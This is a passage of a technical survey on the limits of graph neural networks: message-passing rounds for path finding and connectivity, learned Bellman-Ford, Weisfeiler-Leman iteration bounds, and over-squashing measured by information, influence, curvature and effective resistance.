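Together with the lower bound from the star, this shows that path finding needs exactly D/2 rounds when D is even. Computing distances needs about twice as many. In path finding, a node that finds no mark nearby can infer where the mark must be, but this doesn't help it find the exact distance to a source that could be anywhere along a path.

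### How five-round networks score

On both tasks, Mathys and colleagues trained the same five-round GIN they used for prefix sums. The training set had 1,024 graphs of ten nodes, and each test set had 1,000 graphs. The last column gives the score from outputting 0 at every node in path finding, and from guessing in the distance task.

| Task | Nodes | Node accuracy | Graph accuracy | Node accuracy without using the input |
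|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path finding | 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Path finding | 100 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Path finding | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Distance | 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Distance | 100 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Distance | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The path-finding values in the last column assume that every tree on n numbered nodes is equally likely and that the marks are placed at random. Mathys and colleagues say only that the trees are random. Under these assumptions, the path between the marks contains on average about 4 nodes in a tree of 10, 12 in a tree of 100 and 39 in a tree of 1,000.

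The paper contradicts itself about these results. The table in the main text and the tables in the appendix contain the same numbers but assign them to opposite tasks. The values above follow the appendix, which is very probably right. At 1,000 nodes, one set of scores is close to 0.95 and the other is close to 0.5. A network that always answers "not on the path" would score about 0.96 in path finding, and a network that guesses a parity would score 0.5. If the main text were right, the GIN's score of 0.53 would be for path finding, far below what it could get by always giving the same answer. Another network in the comparison, PGN, scores 0.96 and 0.50, exactly what these two strategies would give.

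On 1,000 nodes, the GIN did no better at path finding than a network that ignores its input. Its node accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.95 between 100 and 1,000 nodes only because the path takes up a smaller share of a larger tree. The failure is much clearer in graph accuracy, as it was for prefix sums.

Limited reach doesn't explain all the errors. A tree of ten nodes has a diameter of at most 9, so five rounds are always enough for path finding at that size, but the GIN still got 23% of the ten-node trees wrong. These errors must come from the training or the limits of the network, whose states had 32 numbers. On trees of 1,000 nodes, by contrast, the diameter is typically around 100 if all trees are equally likely, so five rounds cover only a small part of the tree. More rounds are not sufficient either, since PGN runs 1.2 rounds per node and still makes errors.

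### Learning shortest paths

Because Bellman-Ford fits message passing so well, researchers have asked whether a network can learn it from examples. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate each step of breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, not just the final answers. They expected taking the maximum over neighbours to work best, because these algorithms make discrete choices between neighbours, and their experiments confirmed it. Networks also learned shortest paths better when they learned at the same time which nodes the source can reach.

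Such experiments cannot show that a network will be right on all larger graphs, but Nerem and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for networks that take the minimum over neighbours. In their simplest case, the network has one round and five adjustable weights, and the training set is eight paths with one or two edges each. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these paths, then on any graph its output is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the result of one Bellman-Ford step, plus or minus a further ε.

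Eight tiny graphs are enough because they cover every linear function the network can compute on a training path. There are only four such functions because the network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave others unchanged. If the error is small on all eight paths, the weights must be close to values that make the network add each neighbour's estimate to the edge length and take the minimum.

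The main theorem covers K steps of Bellman-Ford and a network with at least K rounds. The training loss penalizes every non-zero weight. Nerem and colleagues show that fitting their training graphs accurately requires a minimum number of non-zero weights, and that a network that performs Bellman-Ford reaches this minimum. Any network whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible value must therefore compute something close to Bellman-Ford.

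The number of rounds still limits what such a network can do. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, the networks "exactly implement the Bellman-Ford algorithm" and extrapolate to shortest-path problems of any size. In the conference version, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that the network implements K steps and computes K-step distances, meaning the length of the shortest route with at most K edges. In the ring of four nodes, the two-step distance from s to t is 10, although the true distance is 3. For a node more than K edges from the source, the K-step value is still β. So the guarantee covers graphs of any size, but only routes with at most K edges, and by the moved-mark argument no proof could extend it to routes with more edges than the network has rounds.

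Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove a similar result with a smaller training set of K + 1 paths. Ordinary training methods cannot minimise the penalty on non-zero weights, because it jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, so they replace it with a penalty on the size of the weights that is smooth enough for these methods. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the network's error for a K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1). The network must have exactly K rounds. In the proof, the strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training paths grow exponentially with K, which may make the method impractical for long routes, although they outline ways around this.

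They also prove that no anonymous network can approximate the distances unless the source is marked, because nothing else in the input singles out the node to measure from. In their experiments on graphs of 64 nodes, the test error was below 0.004 with a mark and about 0.97 or 0.84 without one, depending on the kind of graph.

Wittig and colleagues trained networks with two and three rounds to perform two and three steps of Bellman-Ford. The error did not increase when the test graphs grew from 64 nodes to 1,024. This is evidence that the networks learned the right rule, but not evidence about long distances, because a two-step distance depends only on the ball of radius 2, however large the graph is.

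The same framework covers other problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems, such as the knapsack problem of choosing items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each node in the graph represents how many items have been considered and the total weight of those taken, and each edge represents taking or leaving the next item. The network therefore needs about one round per item. Wittig and colleagues' guarantee holds for weight limits of any size, but only if the number of items is bounded.

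Neither group proves that training will find a network with a low enough loss. Nerem and colleagues report that gradient descent, the usual training method, found one in their experiments, where they replaced the penalty in their theorem with one on the size of the weights. Wittig and colleagues list the missing proof as a limitation of their work.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* proves that training succeeds for ensembles of infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fix the number of rounds in advance. The training data contain only instructions for what a single node should do with its state and incoming messages, and no graphs. The trained function runs at every node in every round. After each round, a step function turns every number in the output into exactly 0 or 1, so small errors cannot build up over rounds. Each node has a local identifier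 that no other node within two steps shares, and it writes its message into the slot with that number to keep messages from different neighbours separate.

An algorithm that takes L rounds in the LOCAL model takes at most a constant times L rounds in this network. Breadth-first search takes up to D rounds, so the network needs at most a constant times D rounds. The theorem assumes an ensemble whose size grows polynomially with the maximum number of neighbours per node, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds and nodes. A fixed-size state still limits how large a graph the network can handle, because a fixed number of bits can store distances only up to some maximum.

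## One long cycle or two short ones: connectivity and expressiveness

In the tasks so far, a node lacked a distant bit or the position of a distant mark. A network can also lack information about the graph's shape. Suppose one input is a ring (or cycle) of 12 nodes and another is two separate rings of 6, with the same label on every node. The network must decide whether the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of nodes, which is true of the single ring but not of the two rings.

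The number of rounds needed to tell one long cycle from two short ones depends on whether the nodes have identifiers and on what the readout is allowed to do. One round is enough in some settings, while in others the task is impossible however many rounds are run.

### Without identifiers

As with the triangle and the ring of six, every node in both graphs has the same view, so all the states stay equal in every round. If every label is 1 and each round adds a node's state to its neighbours' states, every node holds 3 after one round, 9 after two and $3^t$ after $t$ rounds, whether the graph is one ring or two.

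A readout doesn't help, because it receives twelve copies of the same state in both cases. If half of the test graphs are single rings and half are pairs, an anonymous network is right half the time, whatever its depth, width or training. This result depends on both graphs having the same number of nodes. A readout that adds up the states could tell a ring of 12 from one ring of 6, because the total would be twice as large.

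*Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) describes the general pattern behind such examples. One graph covers another if it can be laid over the other so that each node's neighbours land one-to-one on the neighbours of the node beneath. A ring of 12 nodes covers a ring of 6 by going round it twice. Two rings of 6 also cover it, by going round once each, and in both cases every node underneath has two nodes above it. Angluin observed that anonymous processors cannot distinguish a graph from its cover.

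A port numbering may not help either. Each node numbers its own edges, so it can tell its neighbours apart, but the nodes have no identifiers. If every node in the rings numbers its clockwise edge 1 and its other edge 2, all the nodes still have the same view.

Marking a single node is enough, however, if there is a readout. After two rounds, the mark has reached five nodes in either graph, and the twelve states still match one for one. After three rounds, it has reached seven nodes in the ring of 12 but only six in the pair of rings, because it has gone all the way round the small ring. The readout can tell the graphs apart by counting these nodes. Mathys and colleagues use a similar effect in their Flood and Echo Net. They give an example of two connected graphs that standard networks cannot tell apart because every node has four neighbours. Distances from the net's starting node distinguish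 the two graphs, whichever node it starts from.

### With identifiers

Now suppose the nodes are numbered from 1 to 12 and the network no longer has a readout. Loukas's convention for such decisions is that every node outputs yes or no, and the network's answer is yes only if all the nodes output yes.

Three rounds are enough to separate the two graphs. Suppose one of the small rings consists of nodes 1 to 6 in order. After two rounds, node 1 has collected the path 5–6–1–2–3. In the third round, node 4 appears as the next node on both sides, so the ring has only six nodes. In a ring of 12, a node has collected a path of seven different nodes after three rounds and outputs yes.

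Two rounds are too few. After two rounds, the state of node 1 depends only on the path 5–6–1–2–3. The same path occurs in a ring of 12 that continues through the other seven nodes. That ring is connected, so node 1 must output yes there, and it then outputs yes in the small ring too, because its state is the same. The same argument applies to each of the other eleven nodes, with a different ring of 12 for each. All twelve nodes therefore output yes for the two small rings, although that graph is disconnected. To tell a ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2, the network needs about n/4 rounds. The bound assumes that messages travel only along the graph's own edges, so it doesn't apply to transformers, which connect all nodes directly.

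The three-round procedure relies on knowing that the graph is one of these two. If nodes 1 to 6 form a ring and the total number of nodes is unknown, they receive exactly the same messages whether or not a second ring exists, no matter how many rounds they run, even with identifiers and unlimited width. This doesn't contradict Loukas's result that D rounds are enough for any computable function, because that result covers only connected graphs.

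If every node is given n, about n/4 rounds are enough to decide whether any graph is connected. The smallest separate part of a disconnected graph has at most n/2 nodes, and some node in that part is within n/4 steps of all the others. After at most one further round, this node can detect that the part has fewer than n nodes and no edges leading out of it, so it outputs no. In a connected graph this never happens, and every node outputs yes.

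### What the readout can take over

Loukas pointed out that one round is enough if the nodes have identifiers and the readout is sufficiently powerful. In the rings, each node collects the identifiers of its two neighbours, and the readout receives twelve short lists, such as "node 1 is next to nodes 2 and 6". The readout can then start at node 1, go from neighbour to neighbour and count the nodes until it returns. If it counts twelve, the graph is connected.

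The single round only copies the list of edges, which was already in the input, and the readout then decides whether the graph is connected. To do so, it walks round the ring in up to n sequential steps, none of which counts as a round. The task is as hard as before, but the number of rounds no longer measures its difficulty. If the readout is a trained neural network, it must also learn to decide connectivity from lists of arbitrary numbers.

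Minsky and Papert (1969) addressed the same issue in *Perceptrons*, long before graph neural networks. Their machines decide whether a picture fits a pattern by combining the outputs of many small detectors. They note that without restrictions on the detectors or the combining stage, any computation can count as parallel in some trivial way, so they allowed only a weighted vote, in which the machine answers yes if a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that if each detector covers only a region of limited diameter, no such machine can decide whether a figure is connected.

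Their proof compares four figures, and it also works for rings. Arrange the twelve nodes in four strands, 1–2–3, 4–5–6, 7–8–9 and 10–11–12. Then join the left ends (1, 4, 7, 10) in one of two ways and the right ends (3, 6, 9, 12) in one of two ways:

| Left ends | Right ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 7–10 | 3–6 and 9–12 | two rings of 6 |
| 4–7 and 10–1 | 3–6 and 9–12 | one ring of 12 |
| 1–4 and 7–10 | 6–9 and 12–3 | one ring of 12 |
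| 4–7 and 10–1 | 6–9 and 12–3 | two rings of 6 |

Suppose that each node computes a score in one round, and the readout outputs "connected" if the sum of the scores exceeds a threshold. No node's score can depend on both ends, since a middle node such as 2 has the same neighbours in all four graphs. The sum must not exceed the threshold for the first graph, but changing either the left ends or the right ends alone must raise it above the threshold. Making both changes adds the two increases together, so the sum exceeds the threshold for the last graph too, and the network wrongly classifies it as connected.

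With longer strands, the argument holds for up to n/8 rounds, because no node is close enough to both ends of a strand to receive information from both. For 1,200 nodes in strands of 300, a network with 150 rounds and this kind of readout still fails, even with identifiers and unlimited width.

The proof fails for a slightly stronger readout. If changing either end adds exactly 1 to the sum, the sum is 0 or 2 above its starting value for the two pairs of rings and 1 above it for the single rings. A readout that outputs "connected" only for the middle value classifies all four graphs correctly after one round. Many networks follow the sum with a small neural network, which can compute such a rule.

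Minsky and Papert also proved that an even simpler vote, the all-yes rule, cannot detect connectedness if each detector looks at no more than k points, which may be anywhere in the picture. Suppose two bars are separated by a row of more than k empty squares, and filling any one of those squares would join them. Because the figure is disconnected, some detector must output no. That detector cannot look at every square in the row, so filling one that it misses connects the figure but leaves its output at no. The proof relies on the limited number of points each detector can look at, regardless of how far apart they are.

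The table summarises the settings for a ring of n nodes and two rings of n/2:

| Names or marks | Final step | Rounds for n = 12 | Rounds in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | never | never |
| one marked node | any | 3 | about n/4 |
| identifiers | all nodes must output yes | 3 | about n/4 |
| identifiers | weighted vote | at least 2 | more than n/8 |
| identifiers | unrestricted readout | 1 | 1 |

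### What expressiveness results leave open

The first row of the table is an expressiveness result because it holds for any number of rounds. Research on expressiveness grew quickly after two groups, led by Keyulu Xu and Christopher Morris, published papers in 2019. Loukas summarises these papers as showing that anonymous message-passing networks are equivalent to the Weisfeiler-Leman test. The equivalence adds a converse to the limit described earlier. If the test can separate two graphs, some network can too, provided it has enough rounds and its functions give different outputs for different inputs.

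The n/4 bound is a locality result, so it applies to a fixed number of rounds. For each depth L, there is a pair of inputs that a network with L rounds cannot separate but a deeper network may. Identifiers remove the expressiveness limit for the two kinds of ring, but not the locality limit.

A network can be as expressive as the Weisfeiler-Leman test allows and still fail because it runs too few rounds. The GIN trained on prefix sums used an architecture designed to match the test, but with five rounds it did little better than guessing on long paths. Equivalence with the test helps a designer choose the depth only if it comes with a bound on the number of rounds.

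Expressiveness results also often concern graphs of a fixed size. Wittig and colleagues point out that approximation results derived from them don't show that one network works for graphs of every size. Such a result would still hold if each size needed its own network, with more rounds for larger graphs.

Nor does it follow that a difference is large enough to use. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, notes that standard results ask whether two graphs get different outputs, without controlling how different these are. If each round takes the average of a node and its two neighbours on a ring, a label 15 steps away makes up only $3^{-15}$, or about 7 in 100 million, of the state after 15 rounds. Sverdlov instead asks for a network F with constants c and C such that

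$$c\,\rho(G,H) \le \lVert F(G) - F(H) \rVert \le C\,\rho(G,H)$$

where ρ measures how different the graphs G and H are and c is greater than 0. The left side prevents the outputs for clearly different graphs from being almost equal.

### How many rounds the Weisfeiler-Leman test needs

If all n nodes of a graph start with the same colour, the test can take at most n − 1 steps, because each step before it stops adds at least one colour and there can be at most n colours. It usually takes far fewer. *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and McKay, 2020) cites a result that two steps are enough for almost all large random graphs. The rings need none, since no step splits their single colour.

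A path with n nodes needs (n − 1)/2 steps, rounded down. On the five-node path, the first step separates the two ends from the other nodes because each end has only one neighbour. The second step separates the middle node from v2 and v4, which are next to the ends. On longer paths, this separation moves inwards by one node per step.

For a long time nobody knew whether any larger graph needs the full n − 1 steps. Kiefer and McKay proved that infinitely many do, and that for every n from 10 upwards the maximum is n − 1 or n − 2. In a graph that takes n − 1 steps, each step must split exactly one group of nodes into two, and this split must cause the next one. Such graphs are rare: Kiefer and McKay found 16 among the about 12 million graphs with ten nodes.

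The diameter of such a graph can be as small as 2. This follows from the fact that the test takes the same number of steps on a graph as on its complement, which has the same nodes but joins exactly the pairs that the original does not. Kiefer and de Mel (2025) use this fact in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* to extend their results to graphs with many edges. A node's neighbours in the complement are all the nodes except itself and its original neighbours, so two nodes of the same colour have the same colours around them in the complement exactly when they do in the original.

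In Kiefer and McKay's infinite families, every node has two or three neighbours, so two neighbouring nodes have at most four other neighbours between them. If the graph has ten or more nodes, some node is joined to neither of them, and in the complement that node is joined to both. Any two nodes of the complement are therefore at most two edges apart. For n = 1,000, the complement has diameter 2, and the test takes 999 steps on it.

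The last step separates two nodes whose views are the same down to depth 998. An anonymous network that must give these nodes different outputs needs 999 rounds, even with unlimited messages. If the nodes had identifiers, three rounds would be enough to send the whole graph to every node.

Anonymous networks can need so many more rounds than the diameter because a node's view contains copies it cannot recognise. After two rounds on this graph, every node occurs somewhere in every view, but without names a node cannot work out which copies belong together. It can use only differences in colour, and these appear one after another. A split on one side of the graph causes a split on the other, which causes another split back on the first side, and so on. Each effect travels only a short distance, but a chain of 999 effects takes 999 rounds. (This counts one step of the test as one round, which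 requires messages large enough to carry the colours.)

Port numbers shorten the chain considerably. Hendrickx (2013), in *Views in a graph*, proves that with port numbers, two nodes whose views differ at all already differ at a depth of at most

$$(D+1)\left(1.914 + \log_2 \frac{n}{D+1}\right) - 1$$

if D is below about 0.69n. For 1,000 nodes and diameter 2, this is less than 30.

This is because a list of port numbers works like a set of directions. Suppose the views have already singled out a group of s nodes. From any other node, some set of directions leads to this group, such as "leave by edge 2, then by edge 5". Nodes with the same view have the same directions, and from different starting nodes these lead to different members of the group. So after D more rounds, no group of nodes with matching views can have more than s members. The next split divides some group in two, and one part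 has at most s/2 nodes. Within another D rounds, every group has at most s/2 nodes. There are at most about log₂ n such halvings, and each takes at most D + 1 rounds.

Without port numbers, a small group has no such effect. In a star with 999 leaves, the first step singles out the centre, but the leaves stay in one group forever.

Even with port numbers, D rounds are not always enough. In *Distinguishing Views in Symmetric Networks*, Dereniowski, Kosowski and Pajak (2014) prove that Hendrickx's bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. Their basic example has ℓ + 2 levels of $2^\ell$ nodes each, and each node has a column number written in binary with ℓ digits. All nodes in the top level are joined to one another, and each is also joined to every node below it in its own column, so the diameter is at most 3. At the bottom level, the port numbers depend on the last digit of the column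 number.

The two nodes are in the same level, and their column numbers differ only in the first digit. Edges between neighbouring levels swap two adjacent digits, so a walk down through the levels moves the difference one place at a time towards the last digit, where it becomes visible. The shortcuts through the top level cannot speed this up, because no edge moves the difference more than one place closer to the end. For ℓ = 10, the graph has 12,288 nodes, and the two views are the same down to depth 9, three times the diameter. To get larger diameters, Dereniowski and colleagues replace every edge with a path. The views then match down to a depth that grows in proportion to D log(n/D).

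The number of rounds can be higher still when the two nodes are in different graphs. Krebs and Verbitsky construct pairs of graphs with n nodes each, containing two nodes whose views differ but are the same down to depth 2n − 16√n. For n = 10,000, that is 18,400. Both graphs are long chains, with the two nodes at the near end. The chains differ only at the far end, where the same types of node are arranged differently relative to the near end. The two nodes can therefore be told apart only after information about the near end has travelled the length of the chain and information about the difference has travelled back.

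With a readout over all nodes, the difference doesn't have to travel back, because the readout can use it as soon as it appears at any node. Even so, Kiefer and McKay credit Krebs and Verbitsky with finding pairs of n-node graphs that the test separates only after n − 8√n steps, or 9,200 for n = 10,000. Kiefer and de Mel show that, for n ≥ 3, no pair of graphs with at most n nodes each takes n − 1 steps to separate, which would be the extreme case.

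## Looking up a leaf from the root of a tree: over-squashing

Prefix sums and distances need only a few possible values per state, because each node can combine everything it receives into one short answer. By contrast, *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) introduces a lookup task, NeighborsMatch, in which a great deal of information has to pass through one state, even though every label is within reach and no two leaves look alike.

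The graph is a binary tree of depth r. The root has two children, each of them has two children, and so on down to $2^r$ leaves. Each leaf holds a letter and a key, which is a number that no other leaf has. The root also holds a key and must output the letter of the leaf with the same key. Here is an example with r = 2:

| | leaf 1 | leaf 2 | leaf 3 | leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
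| letter | C | A | D | B |

If the root's key is 3, the answer is D. The letters change places from one example to the next, so the network cannot memorise which letter goes with which key. (In the original description, a node's key is its number of blue neighbours. Alon and Yahav write this number directly into the label, so that the network doesn't have to learn to count.)

All edges point towards the root, so every leaf's label reaches the root after r rounds, but the root's key never reaches the leaves. The nodes in between must therefore pass on the letters for all the keys, although the root will use only one.

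### How wide the state must be

Any two different arrangements of the letters give at least one key a different letter. If the root receives the same messages for both, it outputs the same letter when it holds that key, so it is wrong for one of them. The messages must therefore be different for each of the $(2^r)!$ arrangements.

In many networks, the root adds up its children's messages before using them. This is true of the GIN and of the graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a weighted average of the neighbours' states. All the information about the leaves then arrives as one list of d numbers, where d is the width. With b bits per number, such a list has at most $2^{bd}$ possible values, so

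$$2^{bd} \ge (2^r)! \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{\log_2\big((2^r)!\big)}{b}$$

For r = 8, there are 256 leaves, and 256! is about $2^{1684}$, so the list must hold about 1,684 bits. A list of 32 numbers with 32 bits each holds only 1,024, so the width must be at least 53. For r = 7, 716 bits are enough, which fit in 23 numbers. Each further level more than doubles the number of bits needed, because there are twice as many letters to pass on and each takes one more bit.

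Alon and Yahav divide the number of arrangements by $2^{2^r-1}$ because they disregard the order of siblings. The division is unnecessary, since swapping the letters of two siblings without swapping their keys changes the right answers. With or without it, the deepest tree that fits in 32 numbers has r = 7.

The bound assumes that information from the leaves reaches the root only once. Alon and Yahav gave their networks r + 1 rounds, so the root receives a second list in the last round. Two lists hold 2,048 bits, so the count doesn't strictly rule out r = 8 for these networks, but it does rule out r = 9, which needs about 3,875 bits.

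Alon and Yahav also note that edges in both directions would make the task easier. The root could then send its key down to all the leaves, and the matching leaf could send its letter back up. This takes 2r rounds instead of r, but for r = 8 a message needs only an 8-bit key and an 8-bit letter, plus a marker for "nothing yet".

### What trained networks managed in 2020

Alon and Yahav trained four types of network with 32 numbers per state: GCN, GIN, the graph attention network (GAT), which weights each message by how well it fits the receiver's state, and the gated graph neural network (GGNN), which filters messages through gates. The table gives the share of training examples that each network got right and the smallest width that the counting bound allows if the leaves' information arrives once.

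| r | Leaves | Smallest width | GGNN | GAT | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 64 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 128 | 23 | 0.21 | 0.15 | – | 0.09 |
| 8 | 256 | 53 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | 0.08 |

At r = 5, a width of 4 would be enough in principle, but no network with a width of 32 could fit even its training examples. Alon and Yahav report that networks with 512 numbers per state fit trees only up to r = 7, although 512 numbers hold about 23 times the information needed there. The counting bound shows that every fixed width fails at some depth, but it doesn't explain the errors in this table, which occurred because the networks failed to learn an encoding that their states had room for.

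GAT and GGNN got one level further than the other two. Alon and Yahav's explanation for GAT is that, in the last step, the root can use its key to ignore the child whose half of the tree doesn't contain the answer, so one list has to describe only half of the leaves. They are less sure about GGNN, but suppose that its gates have a similar effect.

A control experiment shows that distance alone was not the problem. Alon and Yahav kept the leaves 4 to 8 steps from the target but used a tree with only four leaves, joined to the target by a chain of nodes. All four types of network reached close to 100% accuracy.

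Later work has solved deeper trees by changing the routes that messages take. *Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lets each node receive messages directly from every node within several steps, and each additional step raises the solvable depth by one. *Escaping Oversquashing* (Marcoccia, 2026) adds a shared memory with separate rows that nodes can selectively write to and read from. This solved the task up to r = 5, while an extra node that pools all the states into one reached only about 10.6% accuracy.

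### Influence as a derivative

Another account of over-squashing measures how strongly one node's label affects another node's final state. The influence of node u on node v after L rounds is the size of the derivative

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert$$

In the five-node example, the state of v3 after two rounds was $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5$. Each coefficient counts walks and is also that node's influence on v3, so v4 has influence 2 and v5 has influence 1. If A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere, these counts are the v3 row of $(A + I)^2$, where the identity matrix I accounts for staying in place.

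Many networks average messages instead of adding them. Let Ã be the matrix whose entry in row v and column u is the weight of u's message in v's update. If each node takes the plain average of its own state and its neighbours' states, this weight is one divided by the number of states averaged.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, bounded the influence between nodes exactly L steps apart by a power of this matrix, multiplied by a factor for how steeply the message and update functions respond to their inputs. Di Giovanni and colleagues extended this in 2023. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing*, restate the later bound as

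$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert \le (c\,w\,d)^L \,\big(\tilde A^L\big)_{vu}$$

Here c is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity (1 for ReLU), w is the largest entry in any weight matrix, and d is the network's width. The bound comes from the chain rule, which gives one term for each walk of length L from u to v. Each round multiplies each term by a factor of at most cwd from the network and by one entry of Ã from the graph.

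### Two triangles and a bridge

Take two triangles, a1–a2–a3 and b1–b2–b3, and join them by a single edge between a3 and b3. Suppose the answer at a1 depends on the label of b1, which is three steps away. With three rounds, the only walk is b1–b3–a3–a1. Node b3 averages four states, a3 also averages four, and a1 averages three, so

$$\big(\tilde A^3\big)_{a1,b1} = \frac14 \cdot \frac14 \cdot \frac13 = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021$$

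For comparison, the corresponding entry for a2, which is in the same triangle as a1, is 0.28, or about 13 times as large. Further rounds add more walks across the bridge:

| Rounds | Entry of $\tilde A^L$ for a1 and b1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.105 |

For a network that only averages, these values are the influences. For any other network, the bound multiplies them by $(cwd)^L$. If cwd is 0.5, the bound falls from 0.0026 after three rounds to 0.0001 after ten, even though there are many more walks. Kormann and colleagues report that Di Giovanni and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases. When the number of rounds is close to the distance, there are too few walks, and when it is much larger, the gradients vanish.

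Greater width raises the bound but doesn't necessarily increase influence across the bridge. Common initialisation methods use smaller weights in wider networks, which offsets part of the increase in the bound. Di Giovanni and colleagues also point out that wider networks may generalise worse, and that widening the network doesn't remove the bridge from the graph.

### Zero influence and weak influence

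The first row of the table shows under-reaching. If u is more than L steps from v, there is no walk of length L between them, so their entry in $\tilde A^L$ is 0 and the influence is 0 for every choice of c, w and d. This restates the round limit in terms of derivatives.

Two rounds are too few whatever the weights are. From the third round on, the entry is positive, and the bound depends on the weights. If cwd is about 3.6, the factor for three rounds is 48 and cancels the 1/48. With larger weights, the bound is too high to rule anything out. The actual influence can be far smaller than this upper bound, and it is 0 if all the weights are 0. Whether the lookup succeeds in three rounds therefore depends on the weights that training finds.

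Information can also survive when its influence is weak. If the state of a1 changes by 1/48 when the label of b1 changes by 1, a later step can multiply the difference by 48, as long as other labels don't drown it out and the numbers are precise enough. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can copy the label of a marked node to another node r steps away in r rounds, on any graph and with only two numbers per state. The network takes the maximum over neighbours instead of the average, so the label doesn't fade. Sverdlov trained a network that copied labels up to 15 steps with 100% accuracy on two kinds of graph.

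Conversely, a leaf can strongly influence the root without giving it usable information. Suppose a network for NeighborsMatch represents the letters as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds them up on the way to the root. Every leaf then has influence 1 on the root, at any depth. But each letter occurs once in every arrangement, so the total is always the same, and the root can't use it to find the letter for its key.

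Weak influence doesn't explain the failures on NeighborsMatch well either. If each node averages itself and its children, the influence of a leaf's label shrinks by a factor of 3 at each step up the tree, so at r = 5, where the tree has 32 leaves, its influence on the root is 1/243. In the longest version of the control experiment, the label passes up two levels of the tree and then through six nodes of the chain, where its influence halves at each node. Its influence on the root is then only 1/576, yet the networks learned this task and not the one with 32 leaves.

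### Curvature, resistance and commute time

Calculating influence requires a particular network, so researchers also look for bottlenecks in the graph alone. Topping and colleagues use a form of curvature, which is negative for an edge whose two ends have little else in common. According to the formula that Attali, Pernelle and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, give, the curvature of an edge that belongs to no triangle and no ring of four is

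$$\frac{2}{\deg(u)} + \frac{2}{\deg(v)} - 2$$

where deg is the number of neighbours. Triangles and rings of four add positive terms, because they provide other short routes.

The effective resistance between nodes u and v is the electrical resistance between them if every edge is a 1-ohm resistor, so it takes all routes into account. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (Miquel-Oliver, Gil-Sorribes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Black and colleagues that puts an upper bound on one node's influence on another. The bound falls as the effective resistance between the nodes rises. Commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from u to v and back, equals the effective resistance multiplied by twice the number of edges in the graph.

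We can compare these measures by replacing the triangles with larger groups of k nodes, in which every node is joined to every other. The distance from a1 to b1 is still three.

| k | Entry of $\tilde A^3$ | Curvature of the bridge | Effective resistance | Commute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/48 | −0.67 | 2.33 | 33 |
| 10 | 1/1,210 | −1.60 | 1.40 | 255 |
| 100 | 1/1,020,100 | −1.96 | 1.04 | 20,594 |

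After three rounds, the influence in the largest graph is about 20,000 times weaker than in the smallest. As the groups grow, curvature and commute time both indicate a worse bottleneck, but effective resistance indicates a milder one, because the extra edges inside the groups provide more parallel routes to the bridge. Effective resistance is reasonable for identifying which pairs of nodes within one graph communicate poorly, but not for comparing graphs of different sizes.

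None of these measures depends on how much information a task requires. In the NeighborsMatch tree, the curvature is −2/3 for every edge between two inner nodes below the root, at any depth. The effective resistance between the root and a leaf is r, because only one path connects them. From r = 4 to r = 8, the resistance doubles, while the information the root must receive grows from 44 bits to 1,684.

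### One name for several problems

Alon and Yahav introduced the term "over-squashing" for the problem of fitting too much information into too small a state. Topping and colleagues later used it for weak influence across bottleneck edges. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) argue that researchers should stop using the term. They propose "topological bottleneck" for a narrow connection in the graph and "computational bottleneck" for the number of messages that feed into a node's state, counting repeats.

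Their examples show that either problem can occur without the other. A node with very many neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single round, even without long distances. In a square grid, the number of messages grows quickly with each round, even though the grid has no narrow connection. They also warn that fixing one problem can worsen the other. Adding edges may widen a narrow connection, but it also adds messages at every node.

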